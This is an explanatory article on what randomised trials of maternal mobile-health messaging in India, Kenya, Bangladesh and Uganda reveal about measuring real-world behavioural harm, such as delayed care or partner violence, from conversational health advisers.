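# What mobile health messaging trials teach about measuring real-world harm from conversational health advisers

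## Health messaging for mothers, conversational advisers and what counts as harm

Maternal health messaging programmes send families texts or recorded calls about pregnancy, birth and infant care, usually timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. They spread during the 2010s, mostly in countries where phones are common and time with a nurse is scarce. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* that 40% of pregnant women in Kenya miss the recommended minimum of four antenatal visits, and that visits in poorer countries often last less than five minutes. Some programmes grew very large. Kilkari, the Indian government's service of weekly recorded calls, had reached over 10 million subscribers in 13 states by April 2019 (LeFevre, Shah and colleagues, 2022, *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication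 program*).

Researchers ran randomised trials, several of them with thousands of women, to find out whether the messages changed what people did. Conversational health advisers have since become available on the same phones. These systems write a new answer to each health question a user types or speaks, and most now use a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A user who acts on a wrong answer can be harmed without anyone noticing. The messaging trials offer methods for detecting such harm, although their planners were mostly looking for benefits.

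### Three kinds of service

Kilkari is the clearest example of a scheduled one-way service. Each week, listeners get a call in which a recorded voice, "Dr Anita", talks for about 77 seconds on a topic suited to that week of pregnancy or infancy. The 72 calls total about 90 minutes and end at the child's first birthday. Listeners cannot ask questions. Text services work the same way. *Assessing a bundle of peer counseling, mobile phone messages, and mama kits*, a trial in Uganda, quotes a text that explains that breastfeeding reduces bleeding after birth, then tells the mother to go to the clinic if the bleeding becomes heavy or she feels faint. She cannot reply to the text, only decide whether to go.

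Two-way texting lets mothers write back. *Associations between text communication engagement and maternal-neonatal outcomes* (Peng, Wetzler and colleagues, 2025) describes Mobile WACh NEO, a Kenyan service that sent women automated texts and had 12 nurses answer their messages during business hours. Over a median of 14 weeks, women received a median of 58 automated messages, sent 24 of their own and got 14 replies from a nurse. A typical exchange might begin with an automated text asking about danger signs, the symptoms in a mother or newborn that call for prompt medical care. The mother answers that her baby feels hot and is breathing fast, and a nurse sends her to a health facility.

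PROMPTS, the Kenyan platform that Vatsa and colleagues evaluated, uses software to assign each incoming question a topic and a priority. The software sends automated guidance in roughly 86% of cases and passes the rest to trained staff, who are on duty day and night.

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a WhatsApp chatbot of the same name that composes answers to questions from pregnant women and new mothers in India, in English, Hindi and Assamese. The chatbot first looks for clues to the user's stage (pregnant, recently delivered, caring for a newborn) and then screens the question for danger. "Baby has fever and is not feeding" triggers a message that experts wrote in advance, telling the user to seek emergency care at once. "What foods increase iron?" passes the screen, so the software searches a library of guidelines and a language model writes an answer from the passages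 found. A last check can still replace that answer with a warning to seek care. The same woman could ask her question of a general-purpose chatbot, which may have none of these steps.

Two of the services fall between the types, and both deal with sexual and reproductive health more widely. *Unintended Consequences of mHealth Interactive Voice Messages Promoting Contraceptive Use* (Reiss, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) tested 11 recorded calls about contraception in Bangladesh. The calls went to women who had just had menstrual regulation, the authorised procedure there for bringing on a missed period. At the end of each call, the listener could press 3 to reach a counsellor or 5 to stop the calls. Uganda's 6001 service sent nothing until a user texted in a topic. Software then searched a database of stored advice, as Jamison, Karlan and Raffler explain in *Mixed Method Evaluation of a Passive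 mHealth Sexual Information Texting Service*.

An evaluator can listen to all 90 minutes of Kilkari before the first call goes out, but can't review the answers MATRI composes until users ask their questions. Those answers may also differ between users or software versions.

### The path from advice to harm

Suppose the mother of a six-day-old writes to a conversational adviser that her baby is hot and feeding badly, and it replies that babies often run warm in this weather and that she should see how he is in the morning. For this advice to cause harm, four things have to happen: the system has to give it, the mother has to understand it, she has to act on it (here, by waiting), and the baby's health has to suffer as a result.

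The system's messages are the easiest part to observe, at least for the company or charity that runs it, which can keep a full log. Outside researchers see that log only if the operator shares it. Even a full log records only what was delivered. LeFevre and colleagues had records of how long each Kilkari call played, and they counted a woman as exposed to a topic if the calls on it had played for at least half their total length. The records could not show who was holding the phone. In many households it was probably the husband some of the time, which is one reason the team also interviewed husbands.

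Message logs don't record what a mother understood. An interviewer can ask her what she remembers, and the Mobile WACh NEO team did something close to this when it checked how many of eight newborn danger signs each woman knew. But mothers often interpret advice with other people. *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions* (Sowon, Maliwichi and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and group discussions about messaging services in Kenya and Malawi. Some of the Malawian women had no phone and used one belonging to a volunteer or a relative. Other people taught women to use the services and vouched for the information. A woman's understanding of a message may therefore partly reflect how someone else, such as her mother-in-law, interpreted it.

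What a mother does after receiving advice is seen mostly by the people in her house. Clinics record visits in a register or on a card, and LeFevre and colleagues used the health card that Indian clinics issue to every pregnant woman, which includes the child's immunisation record. There is no record of what a family puts on the stump of the umbilical cord, so researchers have to ask, as the PROMPTS team did by phone seven to eight weeks after the birth. Waiting to seek care is even harder to detect. If a mother stays at home overnight with a feverish baby, nobody records it, and she may not think of it afterwards as a decision.

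Health outcomes can be observed, because clinicians see sick babies and someone usually registers or remembers a death, but by then their link to the advice is weak. *Digital communication between mothers and community health workers to support neonatal health* (Ronen, Pothan and colleagues, 2024) uses the three delays model, which divides the time lost before treatment into delay in recognising illness and deciding to seek care, delay in reaching a facility, and delay in getting good care on arrival. It cites earlier studies that attribute up to 80% of newborn and child deaths to the first delay. Phone advice mainly affects the decision to seek care. A baby can still die because the road was flooded or the clinic had no antibiotics, and a baby whose mother delayed care because of bad advice may recover anyway, so a single case can't show whether the advice changed the outcome.

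### Five kinds of behavioural harm

Behavioural harm is damage caused when a person acts, or fails to act, on advice. A false statement that nobody follows does not count, nor does rudeness alone.

The mother who waits until morning delays her baby's care. Delayed care is the form of harm that worries doctors most in newborns, who can go from feeding poorly to gravely ill within hours.

Advice can also lead to a harmful action at home, such as giving a newborn sugar water in place of breast milk. A mother in *A Short Message Service Intervention for Improving Infant Feeding Practices in Shanghai* told interviewers that her parents had been feeding her baby sugar water and that the family stopped after one message. This is one woman's recollection of a change for the better, but it is some evidence that text messages can change how families feed their babies. A confident wrong answer could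 presumably lead a family to start giving sugar water.

Sending women for care they don't need is the opposite error. A woman 24 weeks pregnant with mild back pain reads that she should go to hospital today, borrows money for transport, loses a day's pay and comes home with only reassurance. The harm in each case is small compared with a death, but a cautious system may cause many such cases. Jha and colleagues treat this as a direct trade-off, since a system that sends more people to hospital will miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alarms. On their test questions, MATRI failed to refer 31 of the 270 cases that needed care and referred 24 of the 180 that did not. The trade-off also makes clinic visits hard to interpret. If visits fall after an adviser is introduced, fewer women may be making needless trips, or more may be staying at home with a danger sign, and researchers can't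 tell which from the number of visits alone.

A user may also abandon a better source of advice. A pregnant woman might stop talking to the community health worker because the phone answers faster, when the health worker would have seen that her face was swollen. By contrast, most of Kilkari's messages encourage listeners to contact their local health worker, according to *Another voice in the crowd*. Ronen and colleagues planned to compare how often health workers made routine home visits with and without texting, and predicted no difference. That comparison would show whether health workers visited less, but not necessarily whether mothers had stopped listening to them.

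The last kind of harm comes from other people who learn of the advice, such as a husband who picks up the phone and hears a message about contraceptive implants. Reiss and colleagues foresaw this risk. At enrolment, each woman listened to a sample message and said what would happen if her husband, an in-law or another relative heard it, and staff advised any woman with concerns not to take part. The advice in such a case may be correct, so a review of its accuracy would not reveal the danger.

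### How a randomised trial works

Newborns fall ill and die with or without phone advice, so a count of bad outcomes among users proves little about whether the advice caused harm. Trials therefore randomly assign some participants to receive the service and others to a control group that continues with its usual care. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would explain points to the service as the cause.

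An individual trial randomises each woman separately, while a cluster trial randomises whole clinics or villages. The PROMPTS team randomised health facilities because women enrol in the service there. Ronen and colleagues did so because their texting system changes how a health worker spends her day, which affects every household she looks after. Randomising clusters also keeps the groups from mixing. The Kenyan facilities were on average 32 kilometres from the nearest one in the opposite group, although women at control facilities could still join PROMPTS by themselves. Because women at the same clinic resemble each other, a thousand women from ten clinics provide less statistical information than a thousand women chosen individually.

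Many people who get a service ignore it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, so it counts the woman who never picked up a call along with the woman who listened to all 72. Keen users differ from the rest to begin with (in Mobile WACh NEO, younger, better-educated and first-time mothers sent more texts), so comparing them with everyone else would mix up the effect of the messages with those differences. The drawback of counting everyone is that people who ignore the service dilute its measured effect, whether that effect is a benefit or a harm. If only one user in fifty acts on a piece of bad advice, the average will barely change.

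Trials often report a relative risk, which is the share of people with some outcome in the group given the service divided by the share in the control group. When Reiss and colleagues planned their trial, they expected 9.4% of the control group to be using an implant or an intrauterine device after four months, and they wanted to be able to detect a rise to 16.4%, a relative risk of 1.74. A value of 1 means no difference between the groups. For a bad outcome, a value above 1 means it was more common in the group given the service.

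Researchers express the uncertainty in each such figure as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. Suppose a hypothetical trial found a relative risk of newborn death of 1.1, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.5. That result would be consistent with a service that prevents a fifth of newborn deaths or one that increases them by half, so it would be a mistake to report that the service made no difference.

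Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Reiss and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 960 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 9.4% to 16.4%, assuming a quarter of the women would be lost before the final interview. Detecting a smaller effect takes more people. LeFevre and colleagues needed 3,200 women to detect a difference of five percentage points in exclusive breastfeeding, and they raised the target to 5,100 to allow for dropouts, wrong phone numbers and the similarity between neighbours. Both teams chose their sample sizes to detect a hoped-for improvement. The same trial can have far less power to detect a harm, especially a rare one.

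The five trials differ in what they randomised and what they aimed to change. In PROMPTS, the researchers combined their survey questions into six indices, with no single main outcome.

| Trial | Country | Kind of service | Size | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilkari | India | One-way recorded calls | 5,095 women | Reported exclusive breastfeeding to six months |
| PROMPTS | Kenya | Texts with a two-way helpdesk, partly automated | 40 facilities, 6,139 women | Six indices: knowledge, birth preparedness, routine care-seeking, care-seeking for danger signs, newborn care, content of postpartum care |
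| Mobile WACh NEO | Kenya | Texts with replies from nurses | 2,505 women in the message group, compared with a group that got no messages | Death in the first 28 days of life |
| Bangladesh voice messages | Bangladesh | Recorded calls with a keypad menu and access to a counsellor | 969 women | Reported use of an implant or intrauterine device at four months |
| 6001 | Uganda | Automated search of stored advice, by text | Cluster trial | Sexual health knowledge and safer sexual behaviour |

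## What the trials measured: knowledge, reported practice, care-seeking and records

The trials' measures range from how much a mother liked the service to what a clerk wrote in the register. A measure gives stronger evidence of harm the more closely it reflects what she did and the less it relies on her own account, but even the best of these measures would miss some of the five kinds of behavioural harm.

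### Satisfaction, knowledge and intention

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure, because researchers only have to ask users to rate the service or discuss it in a group. A systematic review, *Using mHealth to Improve Usage of Antenatal Care, Postnatal Care, and Immunization*, describes a study in Cape Town in which women told a focus group that text messages had improved their habits, including how regularly they went to the clinic. Exit interviews found no significant difference in knowledge between women who got the texts and women who did not. Neither finding is solid, because the study had lost 88 of its 206 women by then, but users can credit a service with more than a comparison confirms. Ratings are an even worse guide to harm. A mother who is wrongly reassured has reason to be grateful until her baby gets worse, and people who have given up on a service seldom rate it. Complaints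 might reveal a wasted journey or an angry husband, but probably not a delay in seeking care.

To test knowledge in the PROMPTS trial, interviewers for Vatsa and colleagues asked women about danger signs and counted how many signs of labour each could list without a hint. The scoring method can change which group appears to know more. Ochieng', Hariharan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, surveyed mothers in two informal settlements in Nairobi, some of whom had joined PROMPTS. More of the PROMPTS mothers could name at least one newborn danger sign (80% against 63%), but among mothers who could name any, those in PROMPTS named fewer on average (2.0 against 2.3). The second comparison alone looks like harm. If mothers who named none count as zero, the PROMPTS mothers have the higher average, about 1.6 against 1.4.

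A knowledge test detects harm when an adviser has taught something false and the interviewer happens to ask about it, but it misses a wrong answer about a particular baby. A mother can know that fever is a danger sign and still accept a reply that her own baby is only warm from the weather.

Questions about intention come closer to measuring the decision to seek care. When women joined the PROMPTS trial, interviewers described several potentially severe pregnancy symptoms and asked whether they would seek care at once or wait and watch. On average the women got 68% right. Researchers can ask everyone such questions, including women who never fall ill, and a fall in the score would be an early warning of delayed care. But if every symptom on the list is severe, an adviser that tells everyone to go to hospital will produce perfect scores, so a test for needless alarm has to include harmless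 symptoms too.

The other weakness is that people can say they would go to hospital without having to make the trip. People's actions can also change when their attitudes hardly do. In *Evaluating gain and loss-framed mobile messaging to improve maternal health service uptake*, Duguma, Gutema and colleagues (2026) sent some women in Jimma, Ethiopia, texts about the benefits of maternity care and others texts about the dangers of missing it. The women's confidence in managing their own care hardly changed relative to a control group, yet 86% and 89% of the women in the two text groups gave birth with a skilled attendant, compared with 61% of the controls.

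### What mothers say they did

Researchers mostly depend on mothers' own reports to learn what families do at home, and these reports are not always reliable. Jones, Kimenju and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, tested a forerunner of PROMPTS with 901 women who had just given birth at three hospitals near Nairobi. Eight weeks later, every mother they reached reported that her baby had had vaccinations, and 99% reported exclusive breastfeeding. Some of these reports may be true, but mothers know which answers the people running a health programme hope to hear, and researchers call the resulting error social desirability bias.

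In a trial of scheduled messages, women's wish to please the interviewer probably exaggerates the benefit, because those in the message group have heard the approved answer more often. When the advice is harmful, the direction of the bias is harder to predict. Suppose a chatbot recommends sugar water for a newborn. A mother who still believes the advice will readily tell the interviewer she followed it, perhaps more readily than a control mother who gave sugar water against a nurse's instructions, and the trial will overstate the harm. If a nurse has since corrected her, she may not mention the sugar water, and the trial will understate the harm.

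Errors of memory also affect self-reports. *Can women's reports in client exit interviews be used*, a study in Malawi, compared what women said as they left an antenatal clinic with an independent expert's observations of the same visits. The women were fairly accurate about whether they had got iron or malaria tablets, and less reliable about advice on diet or side effects. Studies of conversational advisers face the same problem unless researchers can get the message log, because advice is what users have to remember. Question wording adds further error. *Women's recall of maternal and newborn interventions received in the postnatal period* cites research in Ghana, Bangladesh and Malawi in which women had trouble understanding what a "health checkup" meant. McCarthy, Blanc and colleagues (2016) noted in *Can surveys of women accurately track indicators of maternal and newborn care?* that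 researchers had still not validated most of the survey measures in use for maternal and newborn care.

If both groups forget equally, their errors make a difference harder to detect but don't reverse it. Unequal loss of participants is more dangerous. Jones and colleagues reached only 511 of their 901 women at eight weeks. They list likely reasons such as travel, lost phone lines and phones shared with relatives. A mother in hospital with a sick baby is presumably also less likely than most to answer. The team then moved nearly 40 women who remembered no messages from the message groups into the control group, which undid part of the randomisation. It also excluded two mothers whose babies had died. That may be reasonable in a study of contraception and check-ups, but in a study of harm, those two families would be the most important to learn about.

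Vatsa and colleagues did far better, with response rates of 92% in late pregnancy and 90% after the birth, and no significant difference in loss to follow-up between the groups. But women who had lost a pregnancy or a baby could decline the interview or take a shortened one. This was humane, but it left gaps in the data where the most serious harm would appear. Equal loss to follow-up also doesn't rule out bias, since two groups can each lose a tenth of their women for different reasons.

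### Care-seeking and records

A clinic visit is at least an event that someone other than the mother saw. But the number of visits can mislead, because unnecessary visits can offset those lost to delayed care.

In an invented case, each group has 1,000 newborns, 100 of them seriously ill. Without an adviser, mothers take 80 of the ill babies and 150 of the well ones to a clinic, 230 in all. With an adviser, they take 60 of the ill and 180 of the well, 240 in all. Care-seeking rises from 23% to 24%, which would count as a small success in a trial meant to increase visits, even though 20 more seriously ill babies stayed at home. To detect this, researchers would have to know what clinicians found when the babies arrived and how many ill babies never came.

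One partial remedy is to count only women who had a danger sign. Jones and colleagues did this for mothers' own symptoms after birth and found that 52% of those who got messages had sought care, against 28% of the controls. Only 39 women in this comparison sought care, and the odds ratio of 3.5 has an interval from 1.2 to 10. A deeper problem is that the women themselves reported the danger signs, and messages can change what a woman regards as one. If an adviser persuaded mothers that fever was normal, those mothers would not be counted, and the rate of care-seeking among the rest could even rise.

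Vatsa and colleagues divided the number of women who sought care for a danger sign by the number of women interviewed, which preserves the randomised comparison. But a woman who had no danger sign and a woman who had one and stayed at home then both count as not seeking care. Neither method measures how long women waited before seeking care. A mother who leaves at midnight and one who leaves the next morning each add one visit, and the PROMPTS team had little information on timing beyond how long before the birth women reached the facility.

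Checking answers against records removes most of the bias that comes from respondents wanting to please the interviewer. Duguma and colleagues checked women's reports against their antenatal cards and the birth and postnatal registers of nearby facilities, and confirmed about 82% of them. Where they found no document, they questioned the woman further and kept her answer. The checking is a good model, but there are reasons to be cautious about the trial's large effects. The team changed its antenatal outcome from at least eight visits to at least one after publishing the protocol, and the paper gives inconsistent participant numbers and reports average knowledge scores above 30 on a scale with a maximum of 16.

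Registers have faults too. In *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a study from Mozambique, researchers watched births directly because of the poor quality of clinical records in low-income settings. If clerks forget to record one visit in five in both groups, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction, so careless record-keeping is more likely to hide harm than to create a false sign of it. Records are most useful when the harm is the absence of an event that a clinic would normally write down. For example, if an adviser put parents off vaccines, there should be gaps on their children's vaccination cards.

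Direct observation is better still, but it takes many people. Zhang, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a long-term mentorship program for childbirth providers*, used 90 trained observers to watch 4,377 births in the same 40 Kenyan facilities as the PROMPTS trial. Nobody could observe thousands of homes this way. Clinic observers and records would miss a remedy given at home, a quarrel over a message, or a mother who no longer trusts her health worker.

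### The PROMPTS trial

Sowon and colleagues recount that PROMPTS started as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after birth. Staff were too few for the home visits, so the programme turned the checklist into text messages and combined them with a clinician-supported helpdesk. Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan non-profit that runs PROMPTS, had enrolled more than 750,000 women by November 2021, when the trial began. Women get roughly 10 to 40 messages a month during pregnancy and about 10 a month in the first year after birth. Helpdesk staff answer the most urgent questions within a minute.

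Vatsa and colleagues recruited 6,139 women, on average 30 weeks pregnant, at 40 health facilities in eight counties. Interviewers at the treatment facilities invited women to join PROMPTS. About 85% of those women later reported getting pregnancy messages, compared with 9% at the control facilities. All the outcomes came from two phone surveys, one at 36 to 42 weeks of pregnancy and one seven to eight weeks after the birth. The treatment facilities also got the nurse training that Zhang and colleagues studied, but 97% of the PROMPTS sample had given birth before that training was fully in place.

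The researchers grouped 27 outcomes into six indices and expressed each gain in standard deviations, which measure how widely women's scores spread around the average. Each pair of figures in the table starts with the control group's. "Clear improvement" means statistically significant after adjusting for differences between the women and between the facilities.

| Index | Gain (95% interval) | Clear improvement | No clear change |
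|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | Signs of labour listed (1.81, 2.04); antenatal danger signs (67%, 71% correct) | Danger signs in mothers after birth (68%, 68%) and in newborns (64%, 65%) |
| Birth preparedness | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | Preparations made (1.33, 1.49); arrival less than two hours before birth (25%, 22%) | Plan to breastfeed within an hour (86%, 86%) |
| Routine care-seeking | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | Four antenatal visits (78%, 82%); recommended postnatal visits (41%, 48%); postnatal visit covering the mother's own health (64%, 69%) | Average antenatal visits; birth in a facility; advice sought in pregnancy, for the mother after birth or for the newborn |
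| Care-seeking for danger signs | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) | Mother's danger signs after birth (14%, 16%) | Danger signs in pregnancy (54%, 56%) and in the newborn (22%, 23%) |
| Newborn care | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | Baby always sleeps on back (3%, 5%); frequent singing or talking (82%, 88%) | Exclusive breastfeeding (93%, 94%) |
| Content of postpartum care | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | Mother's health discussed (63%, 68%); mother examined (54%, 61%); family planning discussed (53%, 61%); newborn examined (95%, 96%) | Cervical screening offered (11%, 11%); newborn vaccination (98%, 98%) |

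These gains are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.08 standard deviations moves the average woman from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 53rd. Without the adjustment, only the indices for knowledge and newborn care remain statistically significant. Some improvements in individual outcomes, such as antenatal visits, are no longer significant once the researchers allow for the number of outcomes they tested.

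None of the 27 components the researchers measured got significantly worse. Newborn vaccination came closest, with an interval from one percentage point lower to no change. This is reassuring about those components, but the indices do not cover unnecessary journeys, remedies given at home (apart from what a mother feeds her baby), trust in health workers or husbands' reactions. Reiss and colleagues, by contrast, asked the women in Bangladesh directly about harm.

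The weakest result was for seeking care when a newborn shows danger signs, the behaviour that matters most for delayed care. PROMPTS sent messages that listed these signs and told mothers to go to hospital at once if they saw any, but care-seeking hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom worked on both trials, state that the platform did not affect care-seeking for danger signs. *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, a public summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a partner organisation, omits this result. It describes "broad success" and lists breastfeeding among the improvements, although the trial found no significant difference there.

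The trial randomised an invitation to the whole package, so it can't separate the effect of the automated helpdesk's replies from that of the reminders and scheduled texts, and it is not a safety test of the helpdesk. Jacaranda's own data suggest that about three-quarters of enrolled women, or roughly 64 of every 100 invited, actively engage with the platform by answering its questions or sending their own. If a wrong reply had led 1% of these women to keep a sick newborn at home, care-seeking for newborn danger signs would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. The trial's interval for that outcome runs from one point lower to three points higher, so the trial could easily have missed a harm of that size.

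### How an index can rise while a practice gets worse

With 27 outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, one or two effects would appear significant by chance even if PROMPTS did nothing. Schwab, Janzen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Constructing a summary index using the standardized inverse-covariance weighted average of indicators* that a summary index reduces this problem and can have more power than separate tests. However, good and bad changes can cancel out in the index.

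To build an index like the one used in the PROMPTS trial, researchers first align the outcomes so that a higher value is always better, which means reversing "arrived late for the birth". They then standardise each outcome, usually by subtracting the control group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that visits and percentages share a scale. Finally, they take a weighted average in which outcomes that closely track the others count for less, because they add less new information. If *R* is the table of correlations between the standardised outcomes, each outcome's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse matrix *R*⁻¹, divided by the sum of all the matrix's entries so that the weights add up to 1.

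In an invented index of three outcomes, mothers who attend check-ups also tend to leave the cord stump alone (a correlation of one third), and the baby's sleeping position is unrelated to either. The formula gives sleeping position a weight of 0.4 and the other two outcomes 0.3 each.

| Invented outcome | Control group | Message group | Change in standard deviations, higher is better | Weight | Contribution |
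|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended two postnatal check-ups | 50% | 55% | +0.10 | 0.3 | +0.030 |
| Baby always sleeps on back | 10% | 16% | +0.20 | 0.4 | +0.080 |
| Put a home remedy on the cord stump | 20% | 26% | −0.15 | 0.3 | −0.045 |
| Index | | | | | +0.065 |

The index rises by about as much as the real indexes did in Kenya, even though six more babies in every hundred get a possibly infectious remedy on an open wound. The weights depend only on how the outcomes correlate, not on how severe they are, although an infected cord can kill and a missed check-up usually doesn't.

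Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, argue that choosing an index is a substantive decision and should get the same scrutiny as the rest of a study's design. They write mainly about indices used as explanatory variables, but the warning applies to trial outcomes too. They also point out that weights can be negative. If an outcome had a negative weight, the index would rise as that outcome got worse.

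Vatsa and colleagues published every component alongside its index, so readers can check that nothing like the cord example happened among the outcomes they measured. Researchers looking for harm would do better to name the few dangerous behaviours in advance and test each separately, accepting some false alarms.

### Women who chose to enrol

The Nairobi survey was not randomised. In August 2022, Ochieng’ and colleagues interviewed 738 women and compared the 331 who had joined PROMPTS with those who had not. A health worker had checked 70% of the enrolled mothers after birth, against 60% of the others. In the trial, the gap between the randomised groups was about half as large on the nearest measure, a postnatal visit that covered the mother's own health. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the populations and questions differ, but self-selection would produce a discrepancy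 of this kind.

Enrolled women were wealthier, older and more likely to have been to college than the rest. The researchers adjusted for those differences, but not for unmeasured ones, such as how much a woman already trusted clinics. The comparison of antenatal care has a more basic flaw, because most women joined PROMPTS at an antenatal visit. Higher attendance among enrolled women (96%, against 89% of the rest) was therefore to be expected. The gap in the share with at least four visits (76% against 69%) was not significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports the odds ratio for attending at all, 2.28, as the odds ratio for completing four visits.

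The abstract also describes enrolled mothers as 4.20 times more likely to report a check-up for their baby. That figure is an odds ratio; 99% of enrolled mothers reported a check-up, compared with 95% of the others.

Self-selection made PROMPTS look better than it probably was, and the same advantages of wealth and schooling could have hidden an equally large harm. Self-selection may well make a conversational adviser look worse than it is, since people often turn to one when something is already wrong. A mother who types a question because her baby has a fever is more likely to go to a hospital that week than a mother with nothing to ask, whatever the reply.

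## Unintended effects: partner violence in Bangladesh and riskier sex in Uganda

Two randomised trials, neither of a standard maternal programme, found signs that phone messages had done harm. In Bangladesh, women who got recorded calls about contraception after menstrual regulation reported more violence by their husbands than women who got no calls. The Ugandan trial included both men and women, and people in villages where marketers had promoted a sexual health texting service seemed to be having riskier sex. The evidence from Bangladesh is stronger, though neither result is beyond doubt.

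### The Bangladesh trial

Between December 2015 and March 2016, Reiss and colleagues enrolled women at 41 clinics and hospitals, within two days of their procedure, and randomised 969 of them. The message group got 11 recorded calls over four months and the control group got none. Both groups had the usual counselling at the clinic and were given the number of a call centre. Seven calls were the same for everyone in the message group, and four dealt with the contraceptive method each woman had chosen. In one call, a woman named Mithila explains why she chose an implant after struggling to remember her pills. In another, a "doctor apa", or woman doctor, tells pill users what to do if they miss a dose.

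The calls did not increase the use of implants and intrauterine devices, the most reliable reversible methods. After four months, 12% of the message group and 15% of the control group were using one. The odds ratio, adjusted for women's initial contraceptive method, age and poverty level, was 1.06, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.13. If interviewers had asked only about contraception, the calls would have appeared to have no effect, harmful or otherwise.

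The researchers also asked about violence, which the trial's protocol, *Using automated voice messages linked to telephone counselling* (Reiss, Andersen and colleagues, 2017), lists as a planned secondary outcome. The protocol came out after the four-month interviews had ended, but interviewers had asked each woman about violence when she enrolled, so the team can't have added the subject after seeing the results.

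The researchers had tried to keep the calls from causing trouble at home. Besides screening women with a sample message, staff offered to enrol each woman together with her husband, to phone him and explain the study, or to let her talk it over first. The calls never mentioned the procedure or the clinic. Each woman chose one of five time slots and could stop the calls, though only 12 women in the message group remembered doing so.

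Many women never joined the trial, and staff recalled that they commonly refused because they feared their families would find out about the procedure or because their husbands did not approve. The trial therefore probably left out some of the women at greatest risk. A woman who opens a chatbot on a shared phone goes through no such screening, so the danger to her could be greater.

The table gives the answers women gave at four months, when interviewers reached about 80% of each group.

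| What the woman reported | Message group | Control group | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband or partner physically hurt her | 42 of 386 (11%) | 25 of 382 (7%) | 1.97 (1.12 to 3.46) |
| Husband or partner forced her to have sex | 47 of 386 (12%) | 36 of 379 (10%) | 1.25 (0.78 to 2.02) |
| In-laws physically hurt her | 6 of 384 (2%) | 4 of 380 (1%) | 1.20 (0.31 to 4.62) |
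| Something good happened because of the study | 28 of 385 (7%) | 13 of 381 (3%) | 2.25 (1.14 to 4.44) |
| Something bad happened because of the study | 2 of 385 (under 1%) | 2 of 381 (under 1%) | Too few to compare |

In the message group, 42 women reported physical violence by a partner and 344 did not, compared with 25 who did and 357 who did not in the control group. That is about four more women in every hundred, with a rough 95% interval from less than one to about eight. The odds ratio, 42/344 divided by 25/357, is 1.74. It rises to 1.97 after adjustment, probably because slightly fewer women in the message group had reported such violence in the year before the trial (12% against 14%).

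### Open and closed questions about harm

The first three rows of the table come from closed questions about specific acts. For example, interviewers asked whether the woman's husband or partner had "hit, kicked, slapped, or otherwise physically hurt" her in the four months since she joined the study. The last two rows come from one open question, in which interviewers asked whether anything, good or bad, had happened to her as a result of being in the study.

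Across both groups, 67 women answered yes to the closed question about physical violence by a partner, but none of them mentioned violence in answer to the open question. The four women who did report something bad described pain or other effects of the procedure or their contraception.

The main weakness of the open question was that each woman had to work out the cause herself. If the calls caused the difference between the groups, then about 25 of the 42 women in the message group would have been hurt anyway and about 17 were hurt because of the calls, but no one could have identified those 17. A woman whose husband had hit her before the trial had little reason to connect the next time with a recorded message about implants, even if he had overheard it. With the closed question, she only had to report what had happened. Comparing the randomised groups then showed whether it had happened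 more often among women who got the calls.

Volunteering an account of violence is also harder than confirming one. The interviews were by phone, and a husband or mother-in-law might have been in the room. Anyone listening would hear only "yes" or "no" in reply to a closed question, but to answer the open question a woman would have to describe the violence aloud. Politeness probably also discouraged women from reporting harm, since the people asking about the study's effects were the people running it.

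The open question alone would have made the calls look mildly helpful. Twice as many women in the message group as in the control group said something good had happened because of the study, and complaints were equally rare in both. An operator who invites health chatbot users to report any problems relies on much the same kind of question.

Interviewers asked closed questions about violence but did not ask how often it happened or how severe it was, so the results can't distinguish one slap from repeated beatings. Closed questions also find only the harms that someone thought of beforehand, so an open question is still worth including, provided that a lack of complaints isn't treated as evidence of safety.

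Even the closed question would have revealed nothing without a control group. Half of all ever-married women in Bangladesh have experienced physical violence by a husband, according to a national survey cited by Reiss and colleagues, so 42 reports among 386 women would not have stood out. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. In the message group, 12% of women had reported physical violence in the year before enrolment and 11% reported it four months later, which looks like no change or a slight improvement. But the two questions covered periods of different length, and violence tends to be more common around the time of an unintended pregnancy, so some decline was likely even without the messages. The message group's figure looks bad only when compared with the control group's, which fell from 14% to 7%.

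### More violence, more disclosure or chance

Several things could have made the calls dangerous. An automated call plays its message about contraception to whoever picks up, whereas a nurse could check who was on the line. A husband who overheard might have objected to the subject, learned for the first time that his wife was using contraception, suspected her of an affair, or resented that she had not asked his permission. Or the content may have mattered less than the repeated calls from an unknown number. The control group got no calls on a neutral subject, so the trial can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of the calls themselves.

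If unexpected calls were the problem, a chatbot that only replies to messages would avoid it. If husbands were reacting to what they learned, a chatbot could be worse, because a written conversation stays on the phone until someone deletes it, while the recorded calls left nothing there.

Women in the message group may instead have been more willing to report violence. Four months of friendly calls could have increased their trust in the study team, which fits with the larger number of good experiences they reported. But if violence was equally common in both groups, women in the control group must have been about 40% less likely to report it, which is a large difference in candour. Greater trust should also have raised reports of forced sex, which is surely no easier to discuss with a stranger, but those reports rose less. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the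 interval for forced sex includes a doubling.

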